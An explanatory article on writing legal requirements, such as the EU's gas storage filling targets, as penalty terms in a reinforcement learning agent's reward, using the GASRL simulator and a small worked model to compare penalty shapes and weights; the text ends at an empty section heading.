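# Regulatory constraints as penalty terms in an agent's reward: how to write them, weight them and judge their cost

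## The agent, the rule and the gas storage case

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that the agent's designer computes after each action, such as the profit on a sale or the points won in a game. The agent learns only to raise that number, so a designer who wants it to respect a legal limit has to build the limit into training. One common way is to add a penalty term, which subtracts from the reward when the agent misses the requirement. The deduction depends on how badly the agent missed and on the penalty weight, a number that sets how much reward the agent loses for a given violation.

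Gas storage is a good case to work through because the European Union has a numerical rule for it, and a published simulation includes a version of that rule in an agent's reward. *Natural-gas storage modelling by deep reinforcement learning* (Balaconi, Glielmo and Taboga, 2025) presents the simulator, GASRL, which was built to help policy-makers and market participants analyse storage rules before and after they take effect. GASRL couples a model of the Italian gas market to a single storage operator, a defensible simplification because one company, SNAM, owns around 90% of the country's storage capacity. Each month the operator sets a price, and the market model calculates how much gas consumers demand and suppliers deliver at that price. Any surplus goes into storage, and any deficit is drawn from it. Real operators don't set the national gas price, but a large one can move it by timing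 its purchases and sales, and the model represents this market power as price-setting.

### One month of operation

At the start of each month, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state. In GASRL the state is nine numbers: the seasonal level of demand, two numbers that encode the time of year, the current shocks to demand and to supply, two smoothed averages of past prices (one for consumers, one for suppliers), the stock of gas and last month's price. The agent then chooses an action, which here is a price. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that economists and reinforcement learning researchers use the word "policy" differently. Here it never means a government measure.

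With GASRL's parameters, full storage is 3.0 units, and demand in a seasonally neutral month at a price of 1 is about 1 unit. Suppose that it is summer, demand has dropped to 0.82 while supply stands at 1, and prices have been at 1 for a long time. If the operator keeps the price at 1, about 0.18 units flow into storage. If it raises the price to 1.5, it pays 50% more per unit, but the inflow rises only to about 0.19. A higher price makes suppliers deliver more and consumers burn less, but both react slowly, because only 5% of a new price enters the average that suppliers respond to and 2.5% enters the average that consumers respond to.

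That small gain continues to accumulate, however, because the high price affects the averages for a long time. A rise made in May and reversed in June would add about 0.05 units by the start of November, about five times as much as the same rise in October. An operator that wants full storage before winter therefore has to begin early, and an agent that optimizes only the current month's account will never learn to do so.

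The reward for the month is mostly the change in the operator's bank balance, with deductions for price swings and for letting storage run empty or overflow. In the summer month above, the reward is negative because the operator is buying gas. The operator earns the money back by selling in winter, so the agent maximises the expected total reward over a run of 360 months, or thirty years, rather than each month's reward separately. Later rewards count for less, which is called discounting. GASRL multiplies the reward in month t by 0.99 to the power t, so a unit of reward a year away counts as 0.89 today, and one ten years away as 0.30. A penalty in November still counts at 94% of its size when the agent sets its price in May, so discounting at this rate gives the agent little reason to ignore the coming winter.

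A reinforcement learning agent, as Rawat explains, learns from samples, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It tries prices, records what follows, and shifts its policy towards prices that led to higher total reward. It is not given the equations of the market, whereas dynamic programming, an older method, needs a full description of how states follow from actions to compute a best policy. Balaconi and colleagues trained their operators for 1.5 million steps, or 125,000 simulated years of gas trading, and compared five standard learning algorithms. They chose Soft Actor-Critic, which learned the most reliably.

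After about 4,000 simulated months of training, the operator had learned to move its price with the seasons, in large regular swings, but it was still losing money. The fully trained operator made smaller price changes, tied them more closely to current shocks than to the calendar, and turned a profit. Rawat warns that these training methods can settle on an inferior policy with no outward sign, which matters to anyone drawing economic lessons from an agent's behavior.

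### An objective and a requirement

Profit is an objective, so more is always better, and a loss in March can be made good by a gain in January. A storage target is a requirement that an operator either meets or misses. An operator at 89% of capacity has failed a 90% target, while one at 95% complies no better than one at 90%, and a profitable year doesn't make up for a missed target. A reward combines profit and compliance into a single number, so enough profit can offset a miss. Much of the difficulty with penalty terms comes from expressing a requirement in that form.

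An operator trained on profit alone will fill its storage up to a point, because gas bought in summer usually sells for more in winter. But each additional unit costs the purchase price, a monthly storage charge and the interest that the money would have earned, so the operator stops buying when the expected gain from a later sale no longer covers these costs. That point depends on prices, costs and the weather, and it matches a legal threshold only by luck. The agent observes the month and the stock level, so it has all the information it needs to comply, but it gets no extra reward for reaching 90% rather than 89%.

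Standard economic reasoning suggests that the operator's stopping point will be too low for the public. The last few units in storage are insurance against a severe winter or a cut-off pipeline, and most of the benefit goes to gas users, many of them in other countries. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/1032* (2022) acknowledges that the burden of storing gas is likely to fall on companies in countries with storage sites, while the added security benefits all member states, including those with no storage.

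GASRL estimates, within its own model, how far an operator falls short of storage targets when its reward contains no storage rule. Balaconi and colleagues trained such an operator, and its November stock rose early in training to about 83% of capacity, the target that the European Parliament proposed in 2025. An observer who stopped the training then would have concluded that no rule was needed. With further training, the stock settled at around 73%, about ten percentage points below that target and about seventeen below the 90% target in EU law. This happened even though the operator's own objective, meaning everything in the reward apart from the rule, included a heavy deduction for running out of gas.

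### What the EU rule requires

The 2022 regulation, adopted four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, set a binding "filling target". Under its Article 6a, each member state's underground storage, taken as a whole, had to be 80% full by 1 November 2022 and 90% full by 1 November in each year from 2023. A country that could not meet the deadline because of a site's technical characteristics, such as very slow injection, had until 1 December. The target did not apply during a declared regional or EU-wide emergency. For countries with very large storage relative to their needs, the law capped the obligation at 35% of average annual consumption. That cap would make no difference in GASRL, where full storage holds only about 25% of average annual demand.

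The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/1733* (2025), dated 18 July 2025 and published that September, kept the 90% target but loosened nearly all the rules around it. Member states may now reach the target at any time between 1 October and 1 December, and they need not stay at that level afterwards. A country that reaches 90% on 10 October and starts withdrawing gas the next day has complied. In difficult conditions, such as high prices or a small gap between summer and winter prices, a country may fall short by up to ten percentage points. Countries with large domestic production or a particular kind of slow-filling site may fall short by up to five more, and the European Commission may allow another five for a single season if bad market conditions persist. For an ordinary member state, the minimum in a difficult year is therefore 80%, or 75% if the Commission grants the extra allowance.

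The 83% figure comes from the negotiations that led to this law. In May 2025 the European Parliament voted by 425 to 106, with 43 abstentions, to lower the target from 90% to 83%. According to *Gas storage*, its press release on the vote, speculation around the fixed 90% target was driving up the cost of refilling in summer. Parliament's version also had the window from 1 October to 1 December and barred the various exceptions from taking the obligation below 75%. The final law kept the window and dropped the 83% target.

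Balaconi and colleagues chose 83% because, when they ran their simulations, it looked likely to become law, but they tested it at a fixed date, the beginning of November. GASRL's rule therefore combines the level from Parliament's 2025 proposal with the deadline from the 2022 law. Parliament did not propose this combination, and it was never in force. This does little to weaken the simulation as a study of storage targets in general, but its figures do not describe the effect of the present law, which requires more gas, gives the operator a two-month window in which to reach the target, and allows exceptions when prices are high.

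A second difference between the law and the model matters more for anyone writing a penalty term. The law places the duty on member states, while GASRL places it on the operator. Each government decides how to meet its duty. Under the 2022 law it can, among other options, oblige gas suppliers to store minimum volumes, compensate companies for their losses, or appoint a special body to fill the storage. The 2025 law requires governments to enforce storage obligations on market participants, including through "sufficiently deterrent sanctions and fines", but it sets no amount, so a modeller cannot take the correct penalty weight from the text of the EU rule.

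On 2 December 2026, after a year in which member states missed the target by a wide margin, the Commission proposed letting the rule expire at the end of 2027 and relying more on national risk assessments. Parliament and the member states still have to consider the proposal, according to *EU-Kommission will weg von festen Füllzielen für Gasspeicher*, a report from the news agency dpa in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung.

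### Predicting a firm or controlling an agent

People put penalty terms into rewards for two different purposes, and the same formula can work for one and fail for the other. These purposes fit Rawat's contrast between economics, an "inference culture" whose central task is to understand the world, and reinforcement learning, a "control culture" whose central task is to act in it.

An economist at a central bank may want to predict how a regulated firm would behave. The agent then represents the firm, and the penalty represents what the firm would face for a violation, such as a fine or trouble with the ministry. The simulation succeeds if the agent does what the real firm would do, including breaking the rule when the firm would. If a storage company would rather pay a modest fine than buy expensive gas in August, a simulated company that always complies is a bad prediction. In this use,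 the penalty weight is an estimate of how severe the consequences of a violation would be for the firm, and evidence can show it to be wrong.

Now suppose that the storage company hands its monthly pricing to a trained agent. The agent is then subject to the rule itself, and it succeeds if it meets the requirement in live operation, in bad years as well as good ones, while giving up as little of its own objective as it can. The designer can set the penalty weight to whatever value produces compliance, even if that value doesn't match any fine. An agent that paid the fine because it was cheaper than complying would accurately model some companies, but it would be a serious failure as a deployed system.

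GASRL's purpose puts it in the first kind. Balaconi and colleagues check it as one would check a predictive model, by comparing its prices with real ones, and the results are partly encouraging. The simulated prices follow the seasonal pattern of European gas futures from 2010 to 2024, and both peak in November. Volatility also matches, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers chose the reward's weights partly to reproduce real price volatility. Both checks concern only prices, so neither tests how an operator responds to a storage rule.

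GASRL uses the second kind of penalty weight, set high enough that the operator would almost always meet the refilling requirement, without reference to any fine an Italian company might face. The compliance of the regulated operator, the one trained with the storage penalty, is therefore an assumption of the simulation and not a finding. GASRL can still estimate how much profit an operator loses by complying, and how compliance affects prices and the risk of shortages. Whether a real operator would comply depends on fines and enforcement, which are not in the model.

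## Writing the rule as a term in the reward

To turn a storage rule into a penalty term, a designer has to decide what the violation measure records, on which date and against what level. Other choices are whether the rule has to hold every year or only on average, and how fast the penalty grows as the stock falls further short. The law usually sets the date and the level, and the designer chooses the rest. GASRL covers all of these choices in one short formula.

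### The GASRL reward

Each month the operator receives the reward

R = Δg − θ_v(Δp)² − θ_m m(1 + m̃) − θ_n n(1 + ñ)

where the three θs are weights that the designer sets.

The first term, Δg, is the change in the operator's bank balance. Buying gas reduces the balance and selling gas increases it. The balance earns 0.25% interest a month, and each unit of gas in storage costs 0.005 a month to keep. In the final month of the thirty-year run, the operator also sells whatever gas is left.

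The second term penalizes price swings. Here p is the logarithm of the price, so only the proportional change matters, and a rise from 1 to 1.5 is penalized as much as a rise from 2 to 3. With θ_v at 20, either rise deducts about 3.3 from the reward, and the return to the original price deducts another 3.3. Balaconi and colleagues include this term because a storage company has a public role as well as a private one. Monthly price changes in their simulations have a standard deviation of 27%, so the average deduction is about 1.5 a month, much more than the roughly 0.18 that the operator in the earlier summer example spent on gas.

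The third term covers market failures. The indicator m is 1 in months when customers want more gas than suppliers and storage can provide, or when surplus gas doesn't fit into storage and is wasted, and 0 in all other months. m̃ is the amount of unmet demand or wasted gas.

These three terms make up the operator's own objective, and the fourth is the penalty for the storage rule. The indicator n is 1 if the stock in November is below the required level, and ñ is the shortfall. In the other eleven months n is 0, however little gas is in storage.

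The paper's parameter table gives 20 for θ_v, 1000 for θ_m and 750 for θ_n, the storage weight. The last figure doesn't match the storage experiment, whose description and results caption both give 1000 for the regulated operator and 0 for the baseline operator, which has no storage rule in its reward. Balaconi and colleagues report no run at 750, so their storage results are for a weight of 1000. They have released code in Python and Julia, and anyone who repeats the experiment should set the storage weight explicitly rather than copy it from the table.

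With a capacity of 3 and a target of 83%, the required stock is 2.49. An operator that enters November with 2.20, roughly where the baseline operator settled, has a shortfall of 0.29 and receives a penalty of 1000 × 1.29 = 1290. With 2.48 the penalty is 1010, and with 2.49 it is zero. Adding the last 0.01 units raises the reward by 1010, while adding the 0.28 units before it raises the reward by 280 in total. For comparison, filling the storage from empty at a price of 1 costs 3.

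The fixed part of the penalty, which comes from the 1 in the bracket, makes up more than three quarters of the total at a stock of 2.20 and 99% at 2.48. These shares depend on the units, and a designer who copies the formula into a model with different units gets a different penalty. If the formula measured the shortfall in percentage points of capacity, for example, a stock of 2.20 would be 9.7 points short, the penalty would be about 10,700, and the fixed part would be less than a tenth of it.

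At a weight of 1000, missing the target carries the same penalty as a market failure of the same size. The operator loses 1100 for entering November 0.1 units below the target, even though no customer has gone without gas, and 1100 for leaving 0.1 units of demand unmet in February. Meeting the target rarely conflicts with meeting demand, because gas in storage in November helps to meet demand in February. But setting equal weights is still a judgment about how much the rule matters. It also makes overshooting the target risky, because overflowing storage counts as a market failure and the required level is only 0.51 units below full.

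### How a price becomes a stock of gas

The penalty depends on the stock, but the operator controls only the price. Consumers and suppliers respond to their own slow-moving averages of past prices, or smoothed prices. Demand and supply follow from

demand = seasonal level × (consumers' smoothed price)^(−0.20) × demand shock

supply = (suppliers' smoothed price)^0.30 × supply shock

and next month's stock is this month's stock plus supply minus demand, with a floor at 0 and a ceiling at 3. If both smoothed prices rise by 10%, demand drops by about 1.9% and supply rises by about 2.9%, which adds roughly 0.05 units to storage in a month when each would otherwise be 1.

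Moving the smoothed prices that far takes time or an extreme price. Suppose the operator reaches October with 2.20 units, smoothed prices are at 1, and supply and demand would otherwise balance. To gain the missing 0.29 units before November, the operator would have to set a price of almost 20. Raising the price that sharply would reduce the reward by about 175, and reversing the rise in one step would reduce it by the same amount again. The gas itself would reduce it by about 6. The total loss is very large compared with the operator's ordinary income, but far smaller than a penalty of 1290. The operator can avoid most of this loss by starting in spring.

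Even a good plan can fail, because the operator sets each price before it knows that month's new shocks. A new supply shock is typically about 4%, or 0.04 units, and a new demand shock about 1%. Supply shocks fade fairly quickly, with three quarters of each carrying over to the next month. But 98% of a demand shock carries over, so a run of high demand can drain storage for years.

### What to measure, when, and against what level

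GASRL measures an outcome, the stock. A designer can instead measure the agent's action, as *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (Salaorni, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) does for a battery in a small local power grid. The agent decides how much of the grid's surplus or deficit the battery should handle. If it requests more power than the battery can take or give, the system cuts the request to the permitted amount and deducts a penalty proportional to the excess. The battery therefore always stays within its limits, and the penalty serves only to train the agent not to make impossible requests. This approach needs a limit that the designer can check for each action. GASRL has to measure the stock because no single month's price breaks a storage target.

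The required level can be constant, like GASRL's 2.49, or depend on circumstances. In GASRL's units, the 2025 EU law requires 2.70 in an ordinary year, 2.40 in a difficult one, and 2.25 if the Commission grants its extra allowance. An agent under that rule would have to observe whether the year counts as difficult, because the required level depends on it.

For a target that applies once a year, the agent needs to observe at least the month and the stock, because a stock of 2.0 is comfortable in May but a serious problem in October. GASRL encodes the month as a sine and a cosine, as Salaorni and colleagues do for the time of day and the time of year. This pair of numbers identifies each month uniquely and keeps neighbouring months close together. Numbering the months from 1 to 12 would put December and January at opposite ends of the scale, and a sine alone would give some months the same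 value.

The 2025 law's two-month window would add a third requirement, that the agent's state include the highest level reached since 1 October. A country at 88% in mid-November may not have met its 90% target yet or may have met it weeks earlier, and an agent that sees only the date and the stock can't tell which.

The penalty arrives months after the prices that caused it, and the agent has to learn the connection. Soft Actor-Critic, the algorithm behind GASRL's results, does this by training a second network to estimate the total future reward from each combination of state and price. In early training, a penalty in November lowers the estimate for October states with too little gas. That in turn lowers the estimate for September, and over many simulated years the effect reaches spring. The network then estimates a lower future reward for a low price in May, even though no penalty applies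 that month.

Discounting shrinks the penalty only slightly, even over the longest wait. In December, eleven months before the next check, the penalty counts at about 90% of its size, so the penalty of 1010 for the narrowest miss in the example counts as about 904. The length of a step matters as much as the discount factor. If GASRL ran in daily steps and kept the factor of 0.99, a penalty eleven months away would count at less than 4% of its size, and the agent would have little reason to prepare in winter or spring for the next November.

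A designer could give the agent earlier feedback by adding a milestone for each month, such as a minimum stock for the end of June. The milestones would make learning easier, but they would also make the rule stricter than the law, because they would penalize an operator that filled slowly in June and caught up by October.

### Every November or on average

The EU target applies every year, but designers often write requirements that hold only on average. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common ways to state a limit on an agent's behavior. One of the strictest requires the agent to stay within the limit with certainty at every step, where the limit may vary over time. The storage rule fits this form well because the permitted shortfall is zero in November and unlimited in every other month. A looser form caps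 the probability that a run contains any violation. The most popular form caps the expected total of violations over a run.

A penalty term acts on the expected total of violations. Because the agent maximises expected reward, subtracting a penalty at each violation lowers its objective by the penalty weight times the expected sum of violations, discounted like the rest of the reward. Wachi and colleagues give this simple arithmetic as one reason the expected-total form is popular.

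The expected total penalty does not show how violations cluster. Over a thirty-year run, one operator might have an independent 10% chance of missing the target each November, while another complies every year in nine runs out of ten and misses every November in the tenth. Both average three misses per run, so if their shortfalls are the same size, they receive the same expected penalty. A government would probably much prefer the first operator, because the second sometimes leaves the country short of gas for thirty winters in a row.

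An advantage of averages is that people can understand them. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents of the kind that could control video-game characters and required them, for example, to look at a marker 90% of the time and stay out of lava 99% of the time. They used violation measures that are either 1 or 0 because the average of such a measure is a frequency. A designer can then set the limit directly, without first running experiments to find out what values a more complicated measure takes.

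For a yearly rule, such as a target due each November, the designer has to set the required frequency of compliance as a share of Novembers rather than of all months. An operator that misses the target every November still complies in eleven months out of twelve, or 92% of the time, so it would pass a requirement to comply in 90% of months. Even a requirement of 99% of months allows one miss every 100 months, which is about one November in eight.

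Requiring compliance in a high share of Novembers still allows a fair number of failures over a long run. If an operator has a 99% chance of complying each year, independently of other years, it has only a 74% chance of getting through thirty years without a miss. A designer can cap the chance of any miss by capping the expected number of misses, because the chance can never exceed the expected number. An operator that averages no more than 0.05 misses per run has at most a 5% chance of missing at all. However, a low chance of any miss doesn't guarantee a low average. The operator that misses every year in one run out of ten has only a 10% chance of any miss, but it averages three per run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a suitable limit on the average can guarantee a limit on the probability, although the two are not equivalent.

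A rule that tolerates a fixed number of misses also changes what the agent must observe. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) analyse agents that may never exceed a fixed allowance of violations in any run. In their example, an agent can go left, which earns reward but uses up one unit of the allowance, or go right, which ends the run. The best plan is to go left until the allowance is gone and then go right. An agent that can't see how much remains can stay safe only by going right immediately, which earns the least. The paper therefore includes the remaining allowance in the state. If a regulator allowed two missed Novembers per decade, a storage operator would likewise need to know how many it had used.

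### How the penalty grows

The simplest penalty is a fixed amount for any violation, whatever its size. Other penalties are proportional to the shortfall or to its square, and GASRL adds a fixed penalty to a proportional one. The table shows each design applied to the 83% target, with a penalty weight of 1000.

| November stock | Shortfall | Fixed charge | Proportional | Squared | Fixed plus proportional (GASRL) |
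|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.48 | 0.01 | 1000 | 10 | 0.1 | 1010 |
| 2.20 | 0.29 | 1000 | 290 | 84 | 1290 |
| 1.50 | 0.99 | 1000 | 990 | 980 | 1990 |
| 0 | 2.49 | 1000 | 2490 | 6200 | 3490 |

A fixed charge matches the legal idea that an operator either complies or doesn't. It gives an agent just below the line a strong reason to cross it, but gives an agent far below no reason to add gas unless it can reach the line. Random shocks soften the jump a little. With only a typical supply shock of 0.04 units still to come, an operator that plans for 2.49 will miss about half the time. Planning for 2.53 cuts this to about one time in six and raises expected reward by about 340. For an operator that plans for 2.20, however, another 0.04 units barely changes the chance of complying. A fixed charge therefore offers little guidance in early training, when most of the agent's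 attempts fall far short.

*Battery and Hydrogen Energy Storage Control in a Smart Energy Network* (Samende, Fan and Cao, 2022) applies a fixed penalty of 20 whenever the energy in a battery or the hydrogen in a tank is outside its permitted range. The penalty is the same for a battery slightly over its limit as for an empty one. It also applies only once, so when the battery is already out of range, letting the hydrogen tank go out of range too adds no further penalty. A separate penalty for each store would count both violations.

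A proportional penalty gives the same incentive at every distance from the target. Each extra hundredth of a unit reduces the penalty by 10, whether the store is nearly empty or nearly at the target, so the agent always gains by moving closer. But the hundredth that brings the operator into compliance reduces the penalty no more than any other, although it is the decisive one under the law.

Squaring the shortfall makes the penalty severe when the store is empty and almost negligible just below the target. At 2.20, the next hundredth of a unit reduces the penalty by 5.7, while at 2.48 the last one reduces it by 0.1. Squaring suits harms that grow faster than the shortfall, which may well include the danger of entering winter with low stocks. It works poorly for a legal threshold, because an agent just below the target gains almost nothing by reaching it.

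GASRL's penalty combines a fixed amount, which applies anywhere below the limit, with an amount that grows with the shortfall. The second part adds a modest 10 per hundredth of a unit, but it gives the agent a reason to move closer to the limit while still below it, which the fixed part does not. A designer who wanted a stronger incentive far below the limit could increase the weight on the shortfall alone, but this would require changing GASRL's formula, which multiplies both parts by the same weight.

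The best evidence on how much a penalty's shape matters comes from electricity grids. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, trained groups of agents to keep voltages within 5% of their normal value by adjusting the equipment that connects solar panels to the grid. They compared the absolute deviation from normal voltage, the squared deviation, and a "bowl" that is nearly flat around the normal value and steep outside the permitted range. All three also penalise deviations inside the permitted range. Wang and colleagues warn that the absolute penalty can therefore make agents waste effort on voltages that are already acceptable, while the squared penalty may be slow to guide them back into range.

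Wang and colleagues tested seven learning algorithms on three networks, and no penalty shape was best on all three. On the two smaller networks (6 and 22 agents), the absolute penalty kept voltages in range most often, but it also caused the highest power losses on the 22-agent network. The bowl-shaped penalty kept voltages in range nearly as often and had low losses. The squared penalty came last on both smaller networks, but on the largest, with 38 agents, it had the best results for both voltage control and power losses. Wang and colleagues suggest that its gentler slopes suit large groups of agents that have to adapt to one another.

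That explanation is tentative, and later results count against it. In *Temporal Prototype-Aware Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (2024), which uses the two larger networks and a new learning method, the absolute penalty performs best in most experiments. The ranking of shapes seems to depend on the algorithm and the network as well as on the rule, so a designer has to test several. Balaconi and colleagues report results for only one shape, so their experiment can't show whether a proportional or squared penalty would have produced a different operator.

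## How the penalty weight changes what the agent does

Once a designer has chosen the shape of the penalty, the weight determines how much gas the operator stores. GASRL shows little about this relationship because Balaconi and colleagues report results for only two storage weights, 0 and 1000. A much smaller, invented model that can be solved by hand helps illustrate it. The model uses the 83% target and a preferred stock close to the baseline operator's, but its cost figures don't come from a real company.

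The operator chooses its November stock, I, directly. Without the rule it would hold 2.20 units, and holding any other amount costs it 50(I − 2.20)² in profit. The rule requires 2.49 units, so full compliance costs 50 × 0.29², or about 4.2.

That cost is spread unevenly over the missing 0.29 units, with each addition costing the operator more than the one before. The marginal cost of compliance, which is what the operator loses by storing a small amount more, is 100(I − 2.20) per unit. It rises from zero at I = 2.20 to 29 at the target, so the last hundredth of a unit costs about 0.29.

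### The weight as a price

Under a proportional penalty, the operator loses w for every unit of shortfall, so it keeps adding gas as long as the next unit costs less than w. The stock ends up at 2.20 + w/100, which is 2.30 at a weight of 10 and 2.40 at a weight of 20. At a weight of 29 it reaches the target of 2.49. Above 29 the stock stays at 2.49, even at a weight of 30,000, because there is no shortfall left to penalize.

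With a weight of 20, two thirds of what is needed, the operator stops 0.09 units short of compliance every year, rather than complying in two years out of three. Counting compliant years would therefore show no effect until the weight reached 29.

The squared penalty here is (w/2) × shortfall². (The half simplifies the algebra, and a weight of 1000 in the earlier comparison of shapes corresponds to 2000 here.) The marginal penalty on missing gas is w times the remaining shortfall, so it falls as the operator gets closer to the target. The operator stops where the marginal penalty equals the rising marginal cost, which leaves a shortfall of 29/(100 + w). A weight of 100 closes half the gap and gives a stock of 2.345. A weight of 900 closes nine tenths of it and gives 2.461. Getting within 0.01 of the target takes a weight of 2,800, getting within 0.001 takes 28,900, and no finite weight eliminates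 the shortfall.

Under a fixed charge, the only sensible choices for the operator are to hold 2.20 and pay the charge or to hold 2.49 and avoid it. Anything in between reduces profit without avoiding the charge. The charge has no effect until it exceeds 4.2, when the operator switches to full compliance.

| Weight or charge | Stock, proportional | Stock, squared | Stock, fixed charge |
|---|---|---|---|
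| 4 | 2.24 | 2.211 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.226 | 2.49 |
| 20 | 2.40 | 2.248 | 2.49 |
| 29 | 2.49 | 2.265 | 2.49 |
| 100 | 2.49 | 2.345 | 2.49 |
| 900 | 2.49 | 2.461 | 2.49 |

GASRL's formula, which applies one weight to both a fixed charge and a proportional part, behaves mostly like the fixed charge. In the small model, raising the weight to 3.3 would increase the operator's stock only from 2.20 to about 2.23, and then the stock would jump to 2.49. GASRL's weight of 1000 is about 300 times that threshold. The threshold in GASRL could be quite different, since Balaconi and colleagues do not report their operator's marginal cost.

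All these penalties are zero once the target is met. Many machine-learning systems instead subtract the weight times (2.49 − I) even when that term is negative, so surplus gas earns a bonus. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, criticise this practice for requirements that are not negotiable. They show that in convex problems, such as the small model, a correct weight does exist and equals the marginal cost at the solution (the Lagrange multiplier), which is 29 here. But without a cut-off at the target, any error in the weight, high or low, changes how much the operator stores. At a weight of 40 it would store 2.60, and at 80 it would fill the store. With the cut-off, the designer only has to choose a weight that is high enough.

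Ramirez and colleagues also object that a weight sets a trade-off rather than a level of compliance, so nobody can tell from the weight how much compliance it will produce. They exempt penalties that apply only to violations. In the small model, this exemption seems right above the threshold but too generous below it, because adding a cut-off to the penalty doesn't make the resulting stock any easier to predict from a proportional weight of 20.

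### When a finite weight is enough

Mathematicians call a penalty exact if, at some finite weight, the best choice under the penalty is also the best choice among those that comply. The idea goes back to Eremin and Zangwill. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (Dolgopolik, 2018) gives a formula for the smallest weight that achieves this near a given solution. The formula uses a ratio: the agent's gain from a violation close to the best compliant choice, divided by the violation measure. The smallest exact weight is the highest value this ratio approaches as the violation shrinks to zero. If the ratio grows without bound, no finite weight is exact.

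In the small model, an operator that holds I instead of 2.49 saves 4.2 − 50(I − 2.20)². Divided by the shortfall, this saving is 50(I − 1.91), which is 14.5 at a stock of 2.20 and rises to 29 at the target, the threshold for the proportional penalty. For the squared penalty, the same saving is divided by half the squared shortfall, which gives 480 for a shortfall of 0.1, 5,700 for 0.01 and 57,900 for 0.001. This ratio grows without limit as the shortfall shrinks, so whatever weight the designer picks, a small enough shortfall saves more than the penalty it incurs.

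The proportional penalty is zero above the target of 2.49 and rises at a constant rate below it, so its graph has a kink at the target. The squared penalty rises gradually from zero, and its slope at the target is zero. A very small step below the target therefore adds almost no penalty, but it raises the operator's profit at a rate of 29 per unit. A larger weight doesn't change this, because a slope of zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. Dolgopolik shows that this happens with smooth violation measures in general, because the measure is at its lowest value when the rule is met, so its slope there has to be zero. The exception is a rule that the agent can follow without giving up anything at the margin. An operator that preferred 2.60 anyway would comply under a squared penalty of any weight, or with no penalty.

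The fixed charge jumps at the target, and a jump is a stronger deterrent than a kink only against small violations. At a charge of 1, an operator holding 2.49 has no reason to drop to 2.48, because it would save 0.29 and incur the charge of 1. It does have a reason to drop to 2.20, because it would save 4.2 for the same charge. Dolgopolik's formula for small violations gives a threshold of zero here, and finding the true threshold of 4.2 requires comparing every possible stock. An agent that learns by small adjustments could therefore start at 2.49 and stay there under a charge far too low to make compliance worthwhile. If it started at 2.20, it could stay there even under a charge of 50.

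Whether a finite weight makes the penalty exact depends on how the designer measures violations as well as on the law. For ordinary constrained problems, *A unifying theory of exactness of linear penalty functions II* (2018) gives the standard condition. It shows that the proportional penalty is exact if the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition holds at every best solution, provided that the penalized cost grows without limit far from the solutions. Roughly, the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition requires that an agent at the limit can move into compliance at a steady rate, with no constraint that becomes flat just where it starts to bind. The storage rule meets this condition because each unit of gas reduces the shortfall by one unit. If the designer instead writes the rule as "the squared shortfall must not exceed zero", it permits the same stocks but fails the condition, and a penalty proportional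 to that measure is the squared penalty again.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied the kinked penalty to learning agents. Their method limits an expected total, such as the number of collisions in a run, and penalizes only the excess over the limit. They prove that the penalized and constrained problems have the same solutions once the weight is at least as large as the largest marginal cost among the constraints. At such a weight, the penalty on any violation is at least the marginal cost times the size of the violation. A violation can't add more reward than that, so no violating policy beats the best compliant one.

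The second step of that argument holds when each additional bit of compliance gives up more reward than the last, as in the small model. This is not guaranteed for neural-network policies, and in some problems no fixed penalty weight leads the agent to the right solution.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for systems that must never enter certain failure states. If the fixed penalty for failure is above some finite level, the best unconstrained behavior is also the best safe behavior. The proof requires that actions have predictable outcomes, that the rule tolerates no risk, and that once failure becomes unavoidable, it occurs within a known time.

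A gas operator can become unable to meet the November target well before November. If both smoothed prices are at 1 and supply and demand would otherwise balance, even GASRL's maximum price of 100 adds only about 0.93 units in a month. An operator that enters October with less than about 1.56 units then can't reach the required 2.49 in time, although it hasn't broken a rule yet. Even after discounting, the penalty has to be large enough to deter the earlier decisions that made the miss unavoidable. The bound on the penalty in *Safe Value Functions* grows by a factor of 1/γ^T, where γ is the discount factor and T is the number of steps between the point of no return and the failure. If that gap is eleven months, the bound rises by only 12% with GASRL's monthly steps, but 29-fold with daily steps and the same discount factor.

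Designers sometimes choose smooth penalties anyway, because learning algorithms follow slopes and a penalty has no single slope at a kink. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, use a squared penalty to train agents that explore as widely as possible within a limit. They prove that the final policy comes within a chosen tolerance of the best result and exceeds the limit by no more than that tolerance on average. This may be adequate for a physical quantity, but 2.48 still violates a legal threshold.

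A designer can reduce the problem by smoothing the kink only near its tip, using a penalty that is squared very close to the limit and proportional further away. Censor and Zenios (1997), in the textbook *Parallel Optimization*, show that this gives a solution within the chosen tolerance at a finite weight, which is a constant multiple of the exact penalty's threshold. If the smoothing covers the last 0.01 units in the small model, a weight of 29 gives a shortfall of just under 0.01, whereas the plain squared penalty needs a weight of 2,800. The designer can also set the penalty's target above the legal requirement. A squared penalty with a weight of 900 and a target of 2.522 makes the operator hold exactly 2.49, but the designer must know the marginal cost to find that target.

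Large weights do harm in training, even if they do none in theory. Zhang and colleagues estimate the penalty from runs of the previous policy and show that the worst-case error this introduces grows in proportion to the weight. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can discourage exploration and make the problem numerically unstable, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. In practice nobody knows this threshold, as *Parallel Optimization* points out, so designers have to search for it or let training adjust the weight.

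### Uncertainty and the safety margin

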